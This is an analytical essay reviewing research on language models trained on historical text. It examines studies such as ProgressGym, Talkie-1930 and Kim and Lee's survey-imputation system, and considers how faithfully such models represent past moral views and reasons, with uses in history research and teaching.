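| A black mathematician | 28 | 28 | 28 | 6 |
| A Muslim defacing a monument | 22 | 18 | 26 | 48 |

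The first two rows change in the expected direction. The third is harder to believe, because popular novels of the 1950s are unlikely to have suggested black mathematicians far more readily than those of the 2010s. The counts behind the percentages are also small. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that third-wave feminism may explain why female chief executives rose from 4% in the 1980s model to 12% in the 1990s one, but that is a rise from two completions to six.

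Some of the answers probably did not come from the novels. When the researchers tried an older method that measures word associations directly in the text, they found no chief executives to analyse in the 1950s novels. The fine-tuned model still answered, which they count as an advantage of their approach, but it must have extended what the novels showed about men and women at work or relied on its modern training. Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the novels drive the results, because three different models gave similar answers after fine-tuning. For example, all three made 69% to 73% of nurses women, but they had also learned from modern text, in which most nurses are women too.

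These are associations, not moral verdicts. A model's output can portray a chief executive as male without any statement that a woman should not have the job. The researchers relate the trends to historical events and to scholarship on fiction, so the study does not show whether the models match the opinions people held at the time.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, an early project of this kind, did ask moral questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and gave them a questionnaire of 5,104 items. Some were moral dilemmas, such as whether a student who missed an assignment should invent a family tragedy. Others asked about loyalty, fairness and purity, or about general views of the world. The researchers reduced each model's answers to 19 scores, which measured how likely it was to favour a given rule or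 outlook, and compared centuries by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here *a* and *b* are two centuries' lists of scores. The top line multiplies the scores in pairs and adds the products, and the bottom line adjusts for the overall size of the scores. A result of 1 means the two lists have the same proportions.

In the first set of models, views of the world generally differed more between centuries further apart, but the scores for moral foundations such as loyalty and purity were similar in all nine centuries. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic parts of morality have been stable throughout history. This may be true, but the measure also makes centuries look alike. If one century scores 0.8 for loyalty and 0.4 for fairness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8, their similarity is still 0.8 even though their priorities are reversed.

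The training also made it hard for the models to reflect old values. All of them started as the same modern model. A small modern model cleaned the old texts and was told to translate older English and foreign languages into modern English, so the training text lost much of its period vocabulary. In a published sample, the thirteenth-century model answers a question about God and the king by saying that "in many monarchies" people consider the king appointed by God. A thirteenth-century cleric would more likely have stated this as a truth than reported it as a common opinion. Qiu and colleagues concede that their results suggest a limited ability to reflect historical values, and later trained a second set of models to try to improve on this.

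### Fictional characters and real respondents

Period-trained models learn from novels as well as from sermons and newspapers, so it matters whether fictional characters hold the same views as real people. *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (Chi, Jamalova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 734 leading characters from 160 American films of 1990–2019. A model summarised each character's traits and values from the script. GPT-5-mini then took the role of each character and answered three questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The questions were whether men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, whether men make better political leaders, and whether university matters more for boys.

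The researchers compared the characters' answers with those of real Americans from the same decades, using a five-point scale on which higher numbers mean more support for favouring men. The characters were more egalitarian than real people on political leaders, scoring 0.77 points lower, and on university, scoring 1.21 lower, but they scored 1.57 points higher on jobs. Male and female characters differed more than real men and women did, and the characters' answers varied more from decade to decade, without a steady trend.

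Chi and colleagues point out that films often give admirable values to heroes and objectionable ones to their opponents, so the characters may be more polarised than the audience. But the study cannot show how much of the difference comes from the films, because GPT-5-mini has built-in assumptions about men and women. The prompts did not state a character's gender, but they included the name, which usually reveals it.

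Victorian novels have heroes and villains, so a model trained on them could learn to draw a sharper contrast between good and bad than most Victorians would have in ordinary life.

### Filling the gaps in real surveys

The best match between a model and past opinion comes from a system that does not depend on the model's knowledge of the past. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) estimated what Americans would have said in years when the General Social Survey did not ask a particular question. They used the answers that 68,846 people gave to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021. A language model, Alpaca-7B, turned the wording of each question into numbers. The rest of the system learned numbers for each respondent and each year, and used all three sets to predict whether a given person would agree.

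To test the system, Kim and Lee hid all the answers to some questions in some years. The system's estimate of the share of people who agreed was within five percentage points of the real share 73.6% of the time. They then compared its estimates with polls by other organisations in years when the General Social Survey had not asked the question. The average error was 12 percentage points, close to the average difference of 11.2 points between the General Social Survey and other polls that asked the same question in the same year.

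Same-sex marriage is the study's best-known example of a moral question. The data covered it only from 2006 to 2018, but the system estimated support back to 1972. Its estimates closely match other polls from 1992, when those polls begin, but the estimates for the previous twenty years can't be checked. Many people in 1972 had probably never considered the question, so an estimate for that year may attribute to them an opinion they had not formed.

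The system succeeds because it has the same people's answers to other questions. Kim and Lee measured this by scrambling one kind of information at a time and checking how well the system could still tell people who agreed from people who disagreed. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scrambling the information about respondents cut the score from 0.857 to 0.720, while scrambling the years cut it only to 0.849. When the system predicted answers to questions it had never seen in any year, it came within five points only 17.5% of the time.

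This method can't be extended to periods before surveys began. People in 1850 answered no survey questions, about morality or anything else, so asking a model for their moral views is much closer to the task at which the system did badly.

### Whose morality?

A model that matched the majority view in every poll would still leave out the people who disagreed with it. In the United States of the 1850s, for example, a single answer on whether slavery was wrong would misrepresent most of the country.

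George Fitzhugh, a Virginian lawyer, argued in *Cannibals All!* (1857) that slaves were better looked after than free workers, whose employers owed them nothing beyond their wages. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, told an audience in Rochester in 1852 that their Fourth of July celebrations were a sham to the slave. In 1854 Abraham Lincoln called slavery a monstrous injustice, but said he would not know what to do about it where it already existed, and that his own feelings would not allow freed people to become his political and social equals. Senator Stephen Douglas wanted the white settlers of each new territory to decide for themselves.

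Averaging such views can produce one that nobody holds. Daryani and colleagues used survey questions asking people to rate an action from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). If half of a population answers 1 and the other half answers 10, the average is 5.5, though nobody answered near the middle. A model that answers in prose might similarly say that slavery is a regrettable institution that time will end. Some Americans did think this, so the answer would pass a check for anachronism, but it would misrepresent both Fitzhugh and Douglass.

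Daryani and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the model for the probability of each of the ten ratings, so its answer can describe a divided population. Sampling many answers is a less reliable way to find disagreement. Talkie's split verdicts on hitting children might reflect a real argument in its books, or only the model's uncertainty about how to finish the sentence. Even Kim and Lee's system, which learned from real respondents, usually underestimated how much people within the same social group disagree.

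The answer also depends on who counts as part of the population. Enslaved people were a majority in South Carolina and Mississippi throughout the 1850s. Training a model on what people in South Carolina printed would probably produce the verdict that the state approved of slavery, which is almost certainly false if everyone who lived there counts. The state's voters, newspapers and pulpits are a good guide to the views of people who could vote and publish, but a terrible guide to those of the whole population. Researchers therefore have to specify whose views they mean before checking whether a model's verdict matches them.

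### Matching verdicts with different reasons

People in the same period could reach the same verdict for very different reasons. Hinton Rowan Helper, a white North Carolinian, attacked slavery in *The Impending Crisis of the South* (1857) because he thought it kept the South poor and ruined white people who owned no slaves. He also wanted to send black people out of the country. Douglass condemned slavery because it denied the humanity and natural rights of enslaved people. A test that recorded only verdicts would not distinguish the two men's views, so a model that made Helper talk like Douglass would pass.

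Polls usually have the same weakness. In 1969 some people who approved of married women working told Gallup that a job made a woman's life more interesting and brought in money, while others said it was her right or a matter for the individual. These reasons lead to different conclusions about a woman whose job is dull and badly paid, but the percentages alone do not show which reasons people had.

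Yakura and colleagues collected Talkie's reasons, but their results show little about how typical those reasons are. Across the 25 answers to a question, Talkie often repeated its verdict but almost never gave the same reasons twice. The researchers then chose one answer for each question, partly based on whether people today would understand it and could guess it. This made sense for a guessing game, but it would tend to remove the reasons that sound strangest to modern readers, which are the most useful for studying an unfamiliar morality.

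One volunteer who played the game correctly predicted that Talkie's verdict on interracial marriage would be negative, but got the reason wrong. The volunteer expected the objection to be "tainted bloodline", while Talkie's chosen answer was that racial differences were "hostile to harmony in marriage". Both objections had supporters in the early twentieth century.

### A test of verdicts and reasons

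Dated documents that state both a verdict and the reasons for it would make a better standard than most polls. The debate over the Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854 is a good source of them. The act let settlers decide whether to have slavery in territories from which Congress had excluded it in 1820. About 3,000 New England clergymen signed a petition against the act, calling it a great moral wrong and saying that it broke a national promise, endangered the Union and exposed the country to God's judgment. A model that had a clergyman oppose the act only because slavery violates human rights would get his verdict right but leave out most of the reasons he gave.

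To run the test, researchers would first collect petitions, sermons and speeches from all sides of the debate and remove a random share of them from the training text, along with any reprints and long quotations. They would then describe each removed document's author to the model by date, place, religion, party and occupation, and ask for a verdict on the act with reasons. Historians would compare the real and simulated texts without knowing which is which.

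Researchers could adapt the scale that Yakura and colleagues used to score their volunteers' guesses. A guess that put Talkie on the wrong side got 1 point. A guess with the right side got 3 if it gave another reason or none, 4 if its reason was close to Talkie's, and 5 if the two reasons were essentially alike. Old-fashioned style earned no points. Three human raters using an earlier version of the scale gave identical scores only 58% of the time, but they were never more than one point apart, so people can judge reasons fairly consistently. A historical test should still score verdicts and reasons separately, because on a single scale a model that always picks the right side for modern reasons would get 3 out of 5.

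The scores need a baseline, so historians should also score real authors against others of the same date, party and religion. Two clergymen who signed the same petition might have preached quite different sermons about it. If one clergyman matches another's reasons only half the time, we shouldn't expect a model to do much better from a description alone. Researchers should also give the model some wrong descriptions, as Underwood and colleagues did, to check that it is using the descriptions.

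Recorded votes would help test whether a model can represent disagreement. The House of Representatives passed the Kansas-Nebraska Act by 113 votes to 100. Northern Whigs all voted against it, so anyone who knows a member's party and region can predict those votes. Northern Democrats split almost evenly, so they would be a better test. The model would have to give each man a verdict and reasons that fit his district and career, and about half the verdicts should favor the act.

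Such a test is easier to run on period-trained models, because their builders control the training text. A modern model's training text may include the debate, the roll call and many histories of both. Researchers could instead test it on petitions and letters that archives have not yet transcribed, leaving out the writers' names.

Yakura and colleagues propose a narrower version for individuals, which trains a model further on one person's writings up to a certain date and checks it against what that person wrote later. Frederick Douglass would be a hard case because he held until 1851 that the Constitution protected slavery, then publicly changed his mind and argued that it was an anti-slavery document. A model trained on his writings up to 1850 would probably repeat the old view. That would wrongly predict his view in 1852, but it could still accurately describe how he reasoned in 1850.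 The test should therefore include unpublished writings from before the cutoff as well as later writings.

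## What historians, social scientists and teachers can use such models for

No model has yet passed a test like these, but some uses don't require one that has. How faithful a model needs to be depends on what people do with its answers and whether anyone checks them. A historian looking for ideas for her next archive visit can use a model that is often wrong, because she will check what it gives her. A twelve-year-old who asks a chatbot what Benjamin Franklin thought of slavery will probably believe the answer, so the chatbot needs to be more faithful.

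### Leads for a historian to follow up

*TimeCapsule* treats a model's inventions as prompts for interpretation rather than as mistakes. Its model, TimeCapsuleLLM, has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 136,302 documents from 1800–1875, more than a third of them parliamentary or legal. The model was then given words for things that came later. For "internet", it wrote about the sea and "its great enemy". For "computer", it described an enlarged lung full of pus.

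The researchers explain the lung by a chain of Victorian associations, in which computing suggests statistics, which suggest sickness and death. They don't test this ingenious explanation. Medical texts make up 7% of the documents, so a small model could easily have drifted into medical prose by chance. Victorians also used the word "computer" for a person who did calculations, a meaning the model's output didn't reflect. The researchers could test their explanation by collecting hundreds of completions for "computer" and for made-up words, and checking whether diseased lungs turn up more often for "computer".

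Another of their findings, closer to morality, is that the model associates "progress" with "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary", while a modern model associates it with "improvement" and "invention". These associations can't show how many Victorians thought conquest was justified, but they can prompt a historian to look in the parliamentary debates for who defended conquest as progress and who objected.

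The lead is still useful if she investigates further, but she can't rely on her ear to tell which passages are authentic. When two English scholars judged ten real passages and ten written by the model, nine of their twenty verdicts on the real ones were wrong, though two readers are too few to establish an error rate. One scholar rejected a passage by Dickens because he mistook the Victorian phrase "brick-and-mortar" for an expression from the 1990s. He also accepted a machine-written passage about parish life because it was "boring as hell".

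### What a period took for granted

In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen lists research uses from worst to best, and calls the ranking subjective:

1. Using a model in place of historical sources.
2. Chatting with a simulated Abraham Lincoln or Cleopatra.
3. Exploring the "mental furniture" of a person or an era.
4. Exploring alternative paths, for example by asking a model with a 1911 cutoff how likely a world war is.
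5. Comparing models that learned to converse from different kinds of text, such as court transcripts and etiquette manuals.
6. Simulating debates and trials among ordinary people.

His objection to the simulated Lincoln applies to period-trained models too. Any model asked for Lincoln's private reasoning about emancipation will produce historical fiction, because it has only the words that people left behind.

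Breen imagines exploring a past thinker's ideas and assumptions with a model further trained on the works of Athanasius Kircher, a seventeenth-century Jesuit scholar. A historian could ask it about volcanoes and note which authorities it cites and what it asserts confidently that no modern scholar would. Historians of morality could use the same approach. A model trained on Victorian sermons might cite Scripture against gambling but give no reason why servants owe their masters deference. If the sermons don't argue for this either, the historian has found a belief that preachers thought too obvious to defend.

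This use requires a more faithful model than a search for leads does, because the pattern has to come from the period. A historian could easily mistake a habit from conversational training, or a mixture of views from different decades, for a Victorian assumption.

### An experiment on the illusion of moral decline

Psychologists can also use a period-trained model to study the living people who talk to it. Yakura and colleagues chose their twelve survey questions for an experiment of this kind, which tested whether talking with Talkie-1930 would weaken the *illusion of moral decline*, people's tendency to think that others are less kind, honest and good than people used to be. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert, who documented this tendency in 2023, call it an illusion because people's ratings of the morality of their own time have stayed fairly stable over decades of surveys.

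The 240 participants lived in the United States or Britain. The researchers preregistered their plan and randomly assigned 121 participants to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Everyone first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good today, and how much people valued these things about 20 and about 100 years ago. After these ratings, they learned which kind of model they would talk to. They had a short conversation with it, then tried to predict its verdicts and reasons on four of the twelve questions. They had up to three attempts at each question and received a score after every attempt. Finally, they talked with the model again and repeated the ratings.

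The main outcome was the change in perceived decline over 100 years:

D = rating of people today − rating of people 100 years ago

ΔD = D after the conversation − D before it

Suppose a participant first gives people today a 4 and people 100 years ago a 6. D is −2, and the minus sign means she sees a decline. If she gives a 4 and a 5 afterwards, D is −1 and ΔD is +1, so the gap she sees between past and present has narrowed by one point.

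The table gives the average ratings. The figures for people today follow from the other averages that Yakura and colleagues report.

| Model | 100 years ago, before | 100 years ago, after | Today, before | Today, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 5.49 | 4.66 | 4.69 | 4.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.54 | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.85 |

The average ΔD was 0.87 for Talkie and 0.08 for GPT-5.5. The difference of 0.79 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15) equals 0.56 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which psychologists usually count as a medium-sized effect. Participants' ratings of the past fell, while their ratings of the present did not change significantly.

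Participants who talked with Talkie were also more likely to say the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but not significantly more likely to say it had made them reconsider their own values. Those who predicted Talkie's answers well did not change their beliefs more than those who predicted them badly, so the effect probably didn't depend on learning to reason as the model does.

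### What the experiment can support

Yakura and colleagues set four requirements for experiments of this kind. Their own experiment meets them only in part.

1. Researchers must say which texts the model learned from and what it is supposed to represent. Otherwise readers may take its output for the beliefs of a whole population. The paper describes Talkie's training text, but its only outside check is the comparison with later polls.
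2. The cutoff date must hold for the whole system that participants use. Talkie's does not hold completely, because of leaked facts and the Claude models' part in its conversational training.
3. Researchers must report what participants saw and how they chose it, because those choices can create the contrast that the study then reports. Here the choice of questions helped to make the two models look so different.
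4. The comparison must support the claim about causes. Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability as well as cutoff date, and participants knew that they were talking with a historical model. Yakura and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the whole package, and suggest Talkie's web-trained twin as a closer comparison.

It is harder to say whether the participants' beliefs became more accurate, because nobody has a correct rating of the 1920s to compare theirs with. On average they ended up seeing almost no moral difference between today and a century ago. That fits the claim that moral decline is an illusion, but the surveys behind that claim don't reach back to the 1920s.

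Participants may also have changed their minds for a poor reason. The ratings were about kindness and honesty, while Talkie's answers were about matters such as interracial marriage and the death penalty. Someone who opposed interracial marriage in 1930 might still have been honest. In the free conversations, participants often asked Talkie about women, race and homosexuality, where they probably expected old attitudes to differ most from their own. Yakura and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the change.

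A caricature could have produced the same result. If Talkie is harsher than people were, participants would have lowered their ratings further and the experiment would have looked more successful. Talkie agreed with five of eight old polls, which is too weak a match to rule this out. Participants exposed to Talkie also lowered their ratings of people 20 years ago by more than the others did, although its answers contained no information about 2006. The researchers suggest that people who think worse of 1930 will adjust their view of the years since. The harsh answers may equally have made participants think worse of the past in general.

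The experiment shows that talking with this model can change beliefs about the past, which could happen even if the model were inaccurate. A teacher or museum that wants to correct beliefs also needs evidence that the new beliefs are more accurate. Researchers could test this by showing another group real letters, sermons and newspaper columns from the 1920s on the same questions. If these lowered the ratings about as much as Talkie did, the model would at least be moving people in the same direction as the real sources. Researchers should also repeat the ratings some weeks later, because Yakura and colleagues measured the effect only minutes after the conversation.

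### Historical chatbots in the classroom

One argument for historical chatbots is that they can make history less boring for students. The teacher Heather Brown told Education Week that she hated history at school and wanted her own students to see how it ties in with their lives. EdSurge's *Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?* (2024) quotes Rogoff, who helped make a film with chatbots of its characters, as arguing similarly that young people are more engaged when they can interact than when they sit and watch. EdSurge also reports the main objections, that chatbots may spread errors and stereotypes and that students will spend less time with the sources.

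There is little evidence on what students learn. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in History Education*, a systematic review of AI tools in general, includes only 18 empirical studies, mostly qualitative or mixed-method. In *Conversations for Learning*, Shanghvi, Thakare and colleagues (2025) had 52 middle-school students in India talk with simulations of Gandhi, Einstein, Franklin and two others, but they base their findings on one student's logs. That student moved from factual questions, such as which books Franklin wrote, to moral ones, such as what he thought of slavery. This is encouraging, but without a comparison nobody can tell whether the student would have asked a teacher the same things.

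The slavery question can also produce a misleading answer. Franklin owned slaves for much of his life, and in 1787 he became president of an abolition society in Pennsylvania. A chatbot that plays him without being set to a particular date can give the abolitionist's answer, which is authentic and pleasant to hear, without students learning that he ever thought otherwise. This is more likely if the chatbot tends to soften the views of the people it portrays.

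Engagement is a poor measure of learning. In *Mirroring the Past* (2026), 36 people watched history videos presented by an AI-generated figure, which in one condition had the viewer's own face and voice. Viewers felt more absorbed and closer to the figure that resembled them, but they scored lower on a quiz. Some said in interviews that the figure's strangeness could distract them from the history. The study used recorded videos rather than conversations, so it is only a warning that chatbots might have the same effect.

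One improvement is to tie the answers to documents. The Digital Orientalist's *Voices from the Past* (2025) describes HistFig, a system at Lingnan University in Hong Kong that simulates Chinese historical figures. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and gives the model both the question and the passages. Two of its figures would make a good lesson on marriage, because the revolutionary Qiu Jin campaigned for women's independence while the scholar Gu Hongming defended concubinage. Retrieval can supply their actual arguments, and students can read the passages themselves, but the model may still add a modern reason of its own.

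Teachers can also make checking the chatbot part of the lesson. Gomes, Junco and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots to Support Disciplinary Literacy in Social Studies*, describe an assignment for Spanish-speaking sixth and seventh graders in Illinois. The students questioned a chatbot playing a historical figure, researched the person and judged how reliable the answers were. The assignment seemed to make it easier for them to take part, but Gomes designed and taught it himself, and the study did not measure achievement.

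Students also had to explain the figure's legacy for equality and justice, which they can reasonably do in their own voices. If the chatbot does this in character, it has to discuss what happened after the figure's death, usually in terms the figure never used.

A lesson in which students look for a chatbot's errors can use a less faithful model than a lesson that relies on its answers. But students have to be able to find the errors. A twelve-year-old can look up a wrong date, but will struggle to notice that a reason is modern if she already agrees with it. Teachers can help by supplying a short text by the person the chatbot is imitating and asking which of the chatbot's reasons appear in it.

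Working in pairs may help too. According to *Report from Workshop on Dialogue alongside Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Henrik Tjønn found that Norwegian students who shared a chatbot discussed its answers more deeply than those who used one alone. Students working alone tended to accept what it said. The report adds that conversations improved greatly when a teacher first demonstrated a few critical questions. However, the Historical Association's *Using Large Learning Models in the History Classroom* warns that criticising AI essays would become stale if every course did it.

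*AI-assisted history education in China* recommends separately testing skills such as judging a source and explaining causes, and checking whether students can defend their conclusions without AI. For moral history, a researcher could give students an unfamiliar letter from the period and ask what its writer thought was wrong, and why. The comparison group should spend the same amount of time reading sources with a teacher, because otherwise the study would show only that extra time spent on history helps.

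### Changing one thing about the past

Historians often make claims about what would have happened otherwise, such as that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) turned Northern readers against slavery, but they can't rerun the 1850s without the book. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) proposes that language models could eventually help test such claims. Researchers could remove a writer or an event from what a model has learned and compare its output with the books that exist. They could rerun one moment many times to see how surprising Virginia Woolf was, given the Britain of 1915. Or they could create matched pairs of simulated authors who differ only in one experience, such as migration.

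Wilkens's tests concerned recent fiction. GPT-5, a 2025 model, wrote opening chapters in the manner of prize-nominated novels, and Wilkens compared them with 258 real ones from 2001–2021. Detailed prompts, each with the biography of an invented author, made the chapters much more varied than a one-line request did. Their average similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.58, where 1 means identical. The average for the real novels was 0.64.

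Telling the model to write as if it were a particular year between 2005 and 2016 made no measurable difference. But the real novels hardly changed over that period either, so the test is weak evidence about whether a model could distinguish 1850 from 1860. The test also did not measure the moral views in the chapters.

Counterfactual experiments need a very faithful model, because it has to respond to the change as people of the period would have. To remove *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, researchers would also have to remove the reviews, the stage versions and the proslavery novels written in reply. Wilkens notes that no current method of removing knowledge makes a model behave as if it had never learned it. Training only on text from before the book appeared would avoid that problem, but the model would also lack everything else that happened in the 1850s.

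Comparing versions of a model with and without the book cancels out their shared faults only if those faults affect both versions equally. A model that makes all Northerners too hostile to slavery may show no effect of the book, because few readers are left to persuade. Wilkens accepts that a comparison is no more reliable than the model's underlying picture of the period.

Simulated debates, at the top of Breen's list, are at least as demanding. Breen suggests rerunning the Scopes trial of 1925, in which Tennessee prosecuted a teacher for teaching evolution, with different jurors from the same county. If each simulated juror exaggerates the views of his church or trade, the others will respond to the exaggeration, and the errors may grow as the discussion goes on. A simulation could also miss what mattered in the real case by having the jurors argue about Genesis, which the real jury hardly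 had to consider. Scopes's own lawyer asked them to convict so that the case could be appealed, and they did so in about nine minutes.

### Using a model's answers as evidence

No existing model gives verdicts and reasons that a historian could always trust without checking, so models cannot entirely replace sources. A historian can still use a model's answers in her research if she keeps them separate from her evidence.

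Suppose a historian uses a model to study why American school boards in the 1920s refused to employ married women as teachers. She should record which model she used, what text it was trained on, its cutoff date, how it was trained to converse and the exact wording of her questions. Another historian can then repeat the work, and readers can see, for instance, that the training text included printed books and newspapers but not the boards' handwritten minutes.

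She should then collect many answers, perhaps a hundred, using several wordings, since a small change in wording can alter how a model interprets a question. She should keep both the common answers and the rare ones. For example, 60 answers might give the reason that a married teacher takes a salary from someone who needs it more, and only two that she will neglect her pupils for her own children, but the rare reason might be the one a particular board gave.

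Next she should search dated documents for each reason, and for reasons missing from the model's answer. If a board's minutes from 1924 record the claim that married teachers neglect their pupils, she can cite the minutes and no longer needs the model's answer. If she doesn't find a reason in any document, she may mention it as a guess to test, but she can't attribute it to anyone in the 1920s.
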